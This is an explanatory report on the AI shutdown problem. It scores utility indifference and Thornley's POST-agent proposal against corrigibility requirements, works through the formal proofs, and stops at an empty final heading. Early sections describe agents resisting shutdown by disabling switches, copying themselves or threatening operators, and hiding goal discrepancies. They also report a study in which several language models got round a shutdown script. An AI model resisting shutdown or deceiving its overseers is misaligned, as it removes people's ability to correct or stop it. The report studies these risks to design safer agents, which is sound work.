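# Incomplete-preference shutdown designs scored against the corrigibility requirements

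## The shutdown problem and the list of requirements

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that pursues goals competently and still lets people turn it off. It is a simple case of corrigibility, which concerns whether a system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) put the problem in its standard form, an agent with a shutdown button, and listed what the agent should and should not do about the button. None of the designs the paper examined met all of these requirements.

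The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed training agents that care a good deal about how a life of a given length goes but have no preference about how long it lasts. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this the POST-Agents Proposal, formerly the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. Some requirements on the 2015 list follow from these preferences alone, others need a further premise, and the preferences do not secure the rest.

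### Why an agent with goals resists shutdown

Turning off most software is no trouble. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind. It has no knowledge that people can turn it off and no means of stopping them, so only their wishes matter. Things change with an agent that knows about its off-switch, has some way of interfering with it and acts in pursuit of a goal. For almost any goal, such an agent gets further by running than by sitting idle. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". No survival instinct enters into it. Staying on is useful for fetching coffee and just as useful for making paperclips, so an agent with either goal has some reason to disable the switch, copy itself to another server, block access to its power supply, or threaten the people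 who hold the button. (Talk of an agent's reasons and wants is shorthand. The argument needs only an agent that behaves as though it had them.)

Soares and colleagues make the same point about changing an agent's goals. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which scores how good each outcome is, and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. The discovery does not lead it to accept the correction, because a future in which it maximises U* scores badly by U, which it still maximises. It may even have reason to hide the discrepancy.

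Soares and colleagues reject penalising bad behaviour as a solution. An agent penalised for deception still gains from changing its programmers' beliefs, so it has reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of deception misses. They think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. Taking away the agent's means of resistance is also unattractive. Thornley argued in an earlier forum post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, that the tools an agent could use to resist, such as web browsers and robot limbs, are also what make it useful. The remaining option is to remove the agent's motive to resist.

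Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the motive is as widespread as this argument suggests. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set. An agent that cares about human welfare should also read an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would do harm, and might then prefer to stop. But Garber and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), found that even when a human and an AI have the same payoffs, the AI can still do best by avoiding shutdown if the two see different parts of the situation. Thorstad's objection seems right against the claim that nearly every capable agent would resist in the worst cases. It is a weaker objection to the design problem, since people want a shutdown button mainly for agents whose goals came out wrong.

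The experimental evidence that models resist shutdown is suggestive but rather thin. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A DeepMind team then removed the behaviour entirely in three models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Since the researchers had also told the models to finish the problems, much of this behaviour may be confusion about which instruction took priority. In *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026),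 Thornley and his co-authors describe such tests as toy settings and base their case on what future agents could do.

### Two lists from 2015, and a shorter one

Soares and colleagues begin with an informal description. A corrigible agent has at least these four marks:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
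3. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

They then narrow the topic to the button and state the requirements again as conditions on a utility function. The programmers have a function Uₙ, a first and possibly flawed attempt at writing down their goals, and a function Uₛ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

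1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only in so far as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises Uₙ.

The third desideratum guards against an agent that wants its button pressed. If such an agent cannot reach the button, it may do harm until the programmers press it. The fifth has no counterpart among the informal marks, and it makes the problem hard, since without it an inert machine would pass. Repairing the button is one of the informal marks but has no desideratum of its own.

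Thornley uses a shorter, three-part statement. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. The second part combines two of the 2015 desiderata. The third relaxes another, because an agent can be competent without maximising any particular function. Thornley notes in a footnote that corrigibility also requires the agent to repair the button, let people modify its architecture, and keep doing these things as it creates sub-agents and changes itself. The three-part statement also leaves out general honesty, since the second part covers only manipulation related to the button.

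Thorstad narrows the problem further, to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also replaces the button with any request to shut down, and he removes the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent about to do enormous damage might do well to invite shutdown. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but it does not address the worry that an agent might misbehave in order to get itself turned off, so the ban is worth keeping for ordinary operation.

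Two of the requirements that Thornley dropped matter a great deal if a shutdown button has to work for a long time, because buttons break and capable agents write software and start other agents. Restoring both gives a working list of six requirements.

| Requirement | Informal mark (2015) | Formal desideratum (2015) | Thornley's three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply: shut down after a press | 1 | 1 | Part 1 |
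| Do not prevent the press | 1, and 2 in part | 2 | Part 2 |
| Do not cause the press | 2 in part | 3 | Part 2 |
| Keep the button working | 3 | None | Dropped |
| Pass shutdownability on to new agents and later versions | 4 | 4 | Dropped |
| Otherwise pursue goals | None | 5 | Part 3 |

Sabotaging the button counts as preventing the press. The fourth requirement is about upkeep, meaning whether the agent will use any resources to repair a button that broke by itself or to tell someone about it. Accepting modification has no row because shutdown largely substitutes for it. Soares and colleagues call shutting a system down a "brute form of correction", and people can retrain an agent once it is off. General honesty has no row either, which is a more serious omission because an agent could meet all six requirements and still mislead its operators about the quality of its work.

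Researchers still use the 2015 desiderata to score designs that don't involve incomplete preferences. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) relabels the five desiderata S1 to S5 and proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet them all across a class of environments with a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophic states that the reward wrongly counts as good. His design instead gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority, with deference to the human at the top and the task at the bottom. A design's score always depends on which situations the model includes. For example, the one-round version of Nayebi's model cannot test S4, because no agent in it has time to build another, so he uses a many-round version to address it.

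### How utility indifference scored

Soares and colleagues scored a proposal of their own against the requirements. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to reward the agent according to Uₙ if the programmers don't press the button, and with a fixed amount c for shutting down if they do, but c is difficult to choose.

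For example, suppose that normal operation is worth 10, a press is worth c, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, or 5 + 0.5c. If a trick lowers the chance of a press to 0.1 but reduces the value of normal operation by 1, it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c. The agent prefers this trick to leaving the button alone whenever c is below 7.75. If another trick raises the chance of a press to 0.9 with the same reduction, the agent prefers it whenever c is above 10.25. Between those two values, the agent has no reason to use either trick. But if the tricks reduce the value of normal operation by only 0.1, this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the reduction approaches zero, the range narrows to exactly 10. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any such trick, there is a payoff low enough to make preventing the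 press worthwhile, or high enough to make causing it worthwhile.

Utility indifference, a technique due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payoff so that it always sits at the balancing point. Write a₁ for the agent's first action. Then:

- if the button stays unpressed, U = Uₙ;
- if someone presses it, U = Uₛ + f(a₁), where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁].

E denotes expected value. If the button is pressed, the first term of f adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from Uₛ. So the agent expects the same value from an action whether or not a press follows, namely the expected value of Uₙ given no press. With the figures above, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whatever the chance of a press, and either trick is worth 9.

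The design meets the first desideratum. The correction f depends only on the first action, so it cannot affect the agent's choice at the last step, and after a press the agent does what Uₛ rewards. On a suitable reading, the design also meets the fifth, because until a press comes the agent behaves exactly like a Uₙ-maximiser that is sure no press will come.

It fails the fourth requirement. An agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not give up any Uₙ to make the machinery obey shutdown commands, because f compensates the agent for any loss under Uₛ that the disobedient machinery causes.

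The second and third desiderata are less clear-cut, but the agent fails both. It will not give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely, but it values an action by how things go when no press occurs. It can raise that value by arranging for the press to coincide with bad news, for instance by building a mechanical arm that presses the button if a coin lands the wrong way. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Building such an arm violates the third desideratum, and dismantling a device that would press the button after good news violates the second. In total, the agent meets two desiderata and fails three.

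Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the news management. They were more pessimistic about the fourth desideratum, because the compensation that causes the failure also makes the agent indifferent. The list itself may be partly responsible. A pure Uₙ-maximiser would devote no resources to keeping its machinery stoppable unless Uₙ rewarded that, so the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict until someone specifies how much the agent should devote to it. Setting no limit would be a bad answer, because the agent would then use enormous resources checking and rechecking its own off-switch. Soares and colleagues ended by suggesting that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but they did not know what could replace it.

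### Preferences with gaps

A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so either one is better or the two are exactly equal. Thornley's proposal drops this requirement, and explaining how takes a few terms. Time runs in discrete steps. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends at shutdown. Its *trajectory-length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown, with "never shut down" counting as one more length. For an agent that makes paperclips, ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory of length 2 in which it makes five paperclips, then four, then shuts down. An agent is rarely certain what will follow from an action, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong.

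*Preference* has a purely behavioural meaning here. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose each. Anyone who can offer the agent the same choice many times can therefore find out what it prefers.

An agent that lacks a preference between two options is either indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. Suppose you sometimes pick pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio, but always pick mint choc chip over plain mint. If you are *indifferent* between pistachio and mint, as most people are between two ten-pound notes, any improvement to the mint will settle the choice, so you will always pick mint choc chip over pistachio. If you still sometimes pick pistachio over mint choc chip, you have a *preferential gap* between pistachio and mint. Every improvement or worsening of either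 option creates a preference where there was indifference, but at least one fails to do so where there was a gap. An agent's preferences are *complete* if they contain no gaps. If an agent sometimes picks each of two options, one can find out whether it is indifferent or has a gap only by improving or worsening an option and seeing whether it still picks both.

The distinction matters for shutdown because of two theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper. The first shows that, under some fairly weak assumptions about how the agent reasons, it will try to prevent the button press if it prefers what happens without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what happens after one. One of those assumptions is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such. So a safe agent would need to have no preference either way, and the second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences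 can rarely meet that condition.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it discovers between 0 and 5 of them over either a short or a long trajectory. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer at a given length. Suppose it also lacks a preference between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 3. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between the two, so it prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the short one with 3, and the short one with 4 to the long one with 3. The agent can therefore lack a preference between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. Of the 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6, and in the other 30 or more it prefers shutdown at one time over the other. If its preferences instead have gaps, an extra fact need not create a preference between trajectories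 of different lengths. Such an agent can lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer at each length, as POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) requires.

The proof also assumes that preferences are transitive and that a preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer. Thornley considers which assumption a designer might give up. An agent with few preferences of any kind would escape the theorem but be of little use. Utility indifference escapes it by making preferences depend on the available options, and its score shows how well this approach works. Thornley sees no way that giving up transitivity would help, and chooses to explore giving up completeness.

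### Three verdicts

This report uses three verdicts because a plain pass or fail would hide much of how utility indifference fared. Its problem with news management arises only if the agent can make the button press depend on what it learns, whereas its problem with successors arises whenever building them to obey the shutdown button takes extra resources.

A requirement is *met by construction* if it follows from the agent's preference structure, whatever else the agent wants. It is *met on a condition* if it follows only with a further premise, which must be stated in the verdict. The premise may be about the agent, for example that it is competent in some respect, or about the situation, for example that resisting shutdown uses up resources the agent could have spent on its goals. Developers can test for a premise about the agent before release, but a premise about the situation has to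 remain true afterwards.

A requirement is *not supplied* if the preference structure gives the agent no incentive to meet it, or an incentive against it. Developers then have to train the behaviour separately. That may work, but Thornley turned to preference structure because he doubted that developers could be confident that a trained aversion to tampering with the button was strong and general enough.

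By these standards, utility indifference meets two of the six requirements by construction, since the agent complies after a press and otherwise pursues its goals. The agent also avoids preventing or causing a press, provided that no available action changes which news goes with a press. Utility indifference does not ensure that new agents are shutdownable or that the agent maintains the button. Thornley points out that an agent that acts as though no press will ever come has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to one.

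## How preference gaps produce neutrality about shutdown time

POST describes which lives an agent would choose if it could pick one outright, but agents in the real world can rarely do that. Thornley uses a chain of proofs to get from POST to behaviour around a shutdown button. With some further premises, POST implies *Neutrality*, which means that the agent will not give up anything to change when shutdown comes. Neutrality and a few more premises imply *Neutrality+*, a fuller rule for choosing between uncertain options. The design's performance on the six requirements depends on this chain.

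Thornley proposes to train some of the premises into the agent and expects any competent agent to satisfy the others without special training. One of the premises to train is POST, which requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths.

POST leaves open which goals the agent has, so an agent that wants only paperclips can satisfy it as well as one that wants to raise its user's bank balance. The agent lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. A POST-agent that makes paperclips will sometimes pick a short life with one paperclip over a long life with a million, and sometimes the reverse. Developers can see directly which length an agent has chosen, so POST is easier to reward accurately than most targets. Training gives the agent less reward for choosing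 the same length repeatedly.

### From certain lives to lotteries

POST covers only choices between trajectories, so it needs extending to lotteries. Thornley sorts pairs of lotteries by the trajectory-lengths that have positive probability in each. Two lotteries are *same-length* if they share all of these lengths, *different-length* if they share none, and *part-shared-length* if they share only some. Same-length lotteries can give the same lengths very different probabilities. For example, allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance of length 1 and a 1% chance of length 2, while resisting reverses those figures.

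The extended condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Developers could train agents directly to satisfy it, using the same method as for POST, but it also follows from POST and three premises that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy.

*Negative Dominance* holds that if an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. If X and Y share no trajectory lengths, POST implies that the agent has no preference between any trajectory of X and any trajectory of Y, so by Negative Dominance it has no preference between the lotteries. The case for this premise is strong, because an agent that violated it would always choose X over Y even though it preferred no possible trajectory of X to any possible trajectory of Y.

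Part-shared-length pairs are harder. Suppose option A is certain to earn $3 over a life of length 1. Option B has a two-thirds chance of earning $2 over length 1 and a one-third chance of earning $5 over length 2. A gives the better trajectory two-thirds of the time and never a worse one, so a money-making POST-agent might be expected to prefer it. Two further premises rule this out. *Acyclicity* forbids preferences that run in a circle. *Non-Arbitrariness* says, roughly, that an agent with any preference between part-shared-length lotteries must also have the most natural ones. It must prefer one option to another whenever the first gives a preferred trajectory in nearly every state of the world and a dispreferred trajectory in none. Now take three equally likely states and six options:

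| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each option is better than the one below it in two states and differs from it in length in the third, and F compares with A in the same way. If two states out of three count as "nearly every", the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on through F to A, which violates Acyclicity. Adding more states gives the same result for stricter thresholds. So the agent has no preferences between part-shared-length lotteries.

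Acyclicity is hard to object to. Non-Arbitrariness is less secure, because training might leave an agent with a few stray preferences between part-shared-length lotteries without making it obviously incompetent. But the proof of Neutrality hardly relies on Non-Arbitrariness, since it applies POSL only to lotteries with no lengths in common, and POST and Negative Dominance are enough to establish POSL for those.

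Much more depends on the claim that a deployed agent always faces same-length lotteries. Thornley argues that competence requires this. Suppose an agent takes an action after which it gives some length zero probability. If it updates by conditioning on its evidence, no later observation can raise that probability, so it might accept a bet in which it loses everything if that length comes about and gains nothing otherwise. This is a good reason for an ideal reasoner never to rule out a length, but a weaker reason to expect that a trained network will never treat a tiny probability as zero. If an agent were certain that disabling the button would rule out an early shutdown, then resisting and allowing shutdown would be part-shared-length lotteries. By POSL it would have no preference between them, so it would sometimes resist.

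### Not paying to change the odds

The argument relies most on the premise *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS). Thornley introduces it with an ice cream shop that gives each customer one free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. You lack a preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. For a dollar, the seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice, though he cannot reduce any flavour's chance to zero. Thornley claims that you would reliably refuse. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when one particular flavour came up, or if, instead of paying, you had to accept a blander version of some flavour.

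To state this exactly, suppose lottery X yields X₁ with probability p₁, X₂ with probability p₂ and so on, while lottery Y yields Y₁ with probability q₁, Y₂ with probability q₂ and so on. All of these probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agent prefers X to Y if:

- it lacks a preference between each Xᵢ and Xⱼ;
- it weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, meaning that it prefers Xᵢ or is indifferent;
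- it prefers at least one Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ.

ILPACS is a theorem for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If the agent has no preference between any of the Xᵢ, they all have equal utility, so X has that same utility whatever their probabilities. Y must then have lower utility, since none of its outcomes is better and at least one is worse.

POST-agents have preferential gaps where that agent has indifference, and for gaps the premise is open to dispute. In a standard model of gaps, the agent has several utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only when it ranks higher on all of them. Suppose one function rates mint far above the rest, so that paying for a better chance of mint ranks higher than not paying on that function but lower on another. The agent then has no preference about whether to pay, and sometimes pays. If its utility functions likewise disagreed about the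 value of a long life, it would sometimes pay to avoid shutdown. Thornley says that his verdict on the ice cream holds whether or not your preferences are complete. That is plausible for sensible people, but the concept of a preferential gap doesn't guarantee it.

He has two more arguments. Suppose on Mondays you may either choose a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you must spin but may bribe the seller. Someone willing to spin on Monday and bribe on Tuesday seems confused, since a person who cares enough to bribe should have chosen on Monday. The argument has some force, but an agent with several utility functions could reply that it is only sometimes willing to do either.

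The other argument is that ordinary training instils ILPACS. A coffee-fetching robot's user won't mind if it picks at random between two identical cups, but bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often wastes the user's money, so training will discourage the bribe. Thornley expects this to generalise, because if a trained agent still chooses at random between two options, its user probably doesn't mind which it gets. The argument fits shutdown times less well, because there the developers impose the random choice, and the user may well want the agent to keep running. If developers also rewarded the agent for its total results in situations where it could give something up to keep running, they would be training it to violate ILPACS.

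An agent that fully satisfied POSL and ILPACS would never pay for a longer run, but the evidence so far suggests that training only makes paying less likely. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, training two language models to choose at random between run lengths lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other.

### The proof of Neutrality

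Neutrality applies to any pair of same-length lotteries X and Y. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y given each possible length, and strictly prefers X given at least one length, then it always chooses X.

For the proof, let X₁ be what X yields given the shortest possible length, X₂ what it yields given the next shortest, and so on, and let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the corresponding parts of Y. No two parts of X share a length, so by POSL the agent lacks a preference between them. Since X and Y are same-length, every part has positive probability in both lotteries. The other two conditions of ILPACS are what Neutrality supposes. So the agent prefers X to Y, which on the behavioural definition means it always chooses X.

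Thornley illustrates the result with a paperclip-making agent that can give up a paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Early shutdown (length 1) | Later shutdown (length 2) | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, while a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting at each possible trajectory length. A general result about resistance also requires that resisting leave the agent worse off at each length, as it does here (ReSIC), and a rule for choosing among more than two options (Maximality).

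Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying tax: whether or not you go to jail, you are better off having kept the money, so you should keep it. This fails because keeping the money makes jail more likely. In a footnote, Thornley answers a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car's windshield. Refusing is a mistake there because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. The POST-agent, however, does not prefer a long life with two paperclips to a short life with one, so it loses nothing it cares about by ignoring its effect on the length of its life. The logic of this reply seems right, but the reply does not address Thorstad's further complaint about usefulness, that people often should want an agent to extend its run.

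Another argument for neutrality, which Thornley credits to unpublished work by Sami Petersen, groups together all the trajectories that no preference gap separates. It assumes that an agent prefers X to Y if it does at least as well with X as with Y given each group, and better given some group. This avoids ILPACS, but the premise is already very close to the conclusion.

Both routes conflict with Independence, a standard axiom of expected-utility theory. Independence holds that if you prefer X to Y, mixing each with the same third lottery should not change your preference. Thornley gives a counterexample with three lotteries:

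- X gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
- Y gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.
- Z gives ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

A neutral agent prefers X to Y, because X is equally good at length 1 and better at length 2, where its total is 6 and Y's is 5. But if each is replaced with a lottery that has an even chance of yielding Z instead, the agent prefers the Y mixture, which violates Independence. At length 2, the poor result from Z outweighs X's small chance of a 6 but not Y's large chance of a 5, so the average there is about 1.8 for the X mixture and 2.8 for the Y mixture. Thornley accepts the violation, which exposes neutral agents to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off. Anyone who regards Independence as a mark of competence has a reason to doubt that competent agents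 with preference gaps would satisfy ILPACS.

### Putting every length on one scale

Neutrality often doesn't determine which option the agent should choose. Suppose a money-making agent can Exploit, which earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, or Invest, which earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, there is a small chance of shutdown before the second timestep. Exploit earns $1 more if shutdown comes that early, and Invest earns $2 more otherwise. To decide such cases, the agent has to weigh a gain if shutdown comes at one time against a loss if it comes at another.

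Thornley assumes that, for each length l, the agent's preferences among lotteries confined to that length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity). An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms behaves as though it maximises expected utility. POST permits this assumption because it rules out only preferences across lengths. Each length therefore has its own utility function uₗ, with its own unit. Nothing yet determines whether one unit at length 1 counts for as much as one unit at length 2.

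The *Ramsey Yardstick*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, fixes the exchange rate. Let Xₗ and Yₗ be lotteries confined to length l, and Xₘ and Yₘ lotteries confined to length m. Then

uₗ(Xₗ) − uₗ(Yₗ) = uₘ(Xₘ) − uₘ(Yₘ)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between ½Xₗ + ½Yₘ and ½Yₗ + ½Xₘ. In other words, two improvements are the same size if the agent does not mind which of two equally likely lengths gets the improvement.

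Developers would set the rate by training. To make an extra dollar count equally at lengths 1 and 2, for example, they would train the agent to be indifferent between these lotteries:

- Early gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ with equal probability.
- Late gives ⟨0, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩ with equal probability.

To rule out a preference gap, trainers would also train the agent to always choose whichever lottery is improved, for instance when Early's $1 becomes $2. Thornley proves that, given the premises below, one such pair fixes the exchange rate for all lotteries of those two lengths.

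With the scales aligned, Neutrality+ says that for same-length lotteries X and Y with a finite set I of possible lengths, the agent always chooses X if

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ), summing over every length i in I.

As before, Xᵢ is what X yields given length i. If a dollar counts equally at every length, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

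The proof transfers utility between lengths. Invest is (0, 3) and Exploit is (1, 1), where the numbers are the utilities at lengths 1 and 2. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers Invest to (0, 2.8), a slightly worse version in which the two lengths are equally likely. Moving 1.4 units from length 2 to length 1 turns this version into (1.4, 1.4), and the Ramsey Yardstick implies that the agent is indifferent to the transfer. Neutrality also implies that the agent prefers (1.4, 1.4) to Exploit, which is worse at both lengths. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit. The agent must have preferences about the intermediate lotteries, even if they aren't available options.

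When there are more than two lengths, the proof makes a series of transfers between two lengths at a time. It needs a premise ensuring that the other lengths in the mixture do not disturb the agent's indifference. Full Independence would ensure this, but neutral agents violate it. Thornley therefore uses a weaker premise called Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries (IBIL). Under IBIL, when lotteries X and Y have the same probability distribution over lengths, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it remains indifferent after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery Z.

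IBIL, as stated in the January 2026 version of the paper, is too strong. If Early and Late are each mixed half and half with a certainty of ⟨0, shutdown⟩, IBIL requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures. But mixing adds a chance of earning nothing at length 1, so the probability of Early's dollar given that length falls from 1 to 1/3. Late's dollar is still certain given length 2. Early's mixture therefore scores 1/3 and Late's scores 1, so Neutrality+ requires the agent to choose Late's mixture every time. Since Neutrality+ follows from IBIL and the other premises, those premises contradict one another.

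IBIL can be repaired by restricting it to cases where Z either shares no lengths with X and Y or has the same distribution over lengths as they do. The proofs of Neutrality+ and of the single exchange rate use IBIL only in such cases, and the restricted premise is consistent with the sum rule. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy IBIL and Transitivity by default. The case for Transitivity is strong, but any argument for IBIL has to support the restricted version, which is less obviously a general principle of good reasoning than Independence is.

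### Acting as if shutdown time were fixed

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. For lengths, it scores a lottery X by Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) × P(i | X), where P(i | X) is the probability of length i if the agent chooses X. Neutrality+ omits P(i | X), so the agent behaves like a maximiser that is certain it cannot affect the probability of each length.

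Thornley asks readers to imagine being certain that they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment. You would still save money and start long projects if you thought an early death unlikely, but you would not spend anything on prolonging your life, because you would think it pointless.

The agent can know exactly how a locked door or a copied file would change its chance of shutdown and give that change no weight, so it doesn't need to believe anything false. Thornley counts this as an advantage over designs that teach an agent that shutdown is impossible. Such a belief may be hard to instil, the agent may discover that it is false, and the agent may distort its other beliefs to fit it.

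The plain sum seems to treat every length as equally likely, which would be a poor basis for planning, but developers can correct this with the exchange rates. To make a money-making agent act as though length l were half as likely as length m, they would train it to count an extra dollar at l as equal to an extra 50 cents at m. They can build in any fixed set of probabilities this way, and with careful scaling the rule also works for infinitely many lengths. The quality of the agent's plans then depends on how well developers chose the probabilities, even if the agent has a better estimate of its own.

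A neutral+ agent has complete preferences over same-length lotteries, since it can compare any two by their sums. If a competent agent faces only such lotteries in deployment, none of its choices there will involve a preference gap. The gaps that produce neutrality+ matter earlier, in training, when developers offer the agent choices between different lengths and so shape how it later treats probabilities.

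The order of training may therefore matter. A competent agent that never rules out a length would presumably not do so in training either, so it would treat a length described as certain as only very likely. It would then be choosing between same-length lotteries, even in exercises meant to instil preference gaps between different-length lotteries. Developers may need to instil the gaps while the agent still believes the stated lengths, and then rely on the gaps lasting.

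The premises matter to different parts of the chain:

| Premise | Trained or expected | Case for it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST | Trained | Simple and easy to observe; must be shown in agents | The whole derivation |
| Negative Dominance | Expected | Strong | Neutrality, unless developers train POSL directly |
| Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness | Expected | Strong for the former, moderate for the latter | Only the part of POSL about part-shared lengths |
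| Positive probability for every length | Expected | Strong for ideal reasoners, less so for trained networks | Neutrality no longer covers every choice in deployment |
| ILPACS | Expected | Intuitive, but disputable for agents with gaps | Neutrality |
| Expected utility within each length | Assumed | Standard, though real agents may only approximate it | Neutrality+ |
| Ramsey Yardstick | Trained | Feasible in principle | Neutrality+ |
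| Transitivity and restricted IBIL | Expected | Strong for the former, moderate for the latter | Neutrality+ |

### From Timestep Dominance to Neutrality

In his 2024 forum post, Thornley proposed two separate principles, POST and Timestep Dominance, and did not derive Neutrality. He represented the agent's success at each timestep by a number and added these numbers to score a trajectory. One lottery *timestep-dominates* another if its expected total is at least as high given shutdown at each timestep, and higher given shutdown at some timestep. The Timestep Dominance Principle says that the agent prefers the dominating lottery. Neutrality keeps this structure but replaces the totals with the agent's preferences at each trajectory length, so it does not require adding up scores over time.

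In the 2024 post, developers were to train Timestep Dominance directly, by offering the agent choices between lotteries and giving it less reward for picking a dominated one. POST had a supporting role because Thornley thought that an agent used to choosing at random between shutdown times would be less inclined to give something up to change them. He defended this with an early form of ILPACS and the example of the bribed barista. In a later forum comment, he said there were theoretical reasons to expect agents that satisfy POST to be neutral when choosing between lotteries. The 2025 paper, which replaced the 2024 post, proved this and made POST the main target of training. ILPACS, previously a reason for optimism about training, became a premise of the proof.

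The rule for choosing among undominated lotteries also changed. One candidate in 2024 was to maximise the expected total, which would have made the probability of a longer life affect the decision again. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩, and another gives a 10% chance of ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and a 90% chance of ⟨0, 2.5, shutdown⟩. Neither dominates the other. Their expected totals are 1.5 and 2.25, so an agent following the 2024 candidate chooses the second, largely because it makes a long life more likely. Neutrality+ gives them scores of 3 and 2.5, so an agent following it chooses the first.

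Thornley revised the paper again in July 2026, and its abstract still presents the same argument, in which developers train agents to satisfy POST, which together with other conditions implies Neutrality+. If agents learn POST but still sometimes give something up to postpone shutdown, developers can supplement this training with the older plan of penalising those sacrifices directly. They would then have to show that the penalty training generalises to kinds of sacrifice it never included.

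## What has been shown in trained agents

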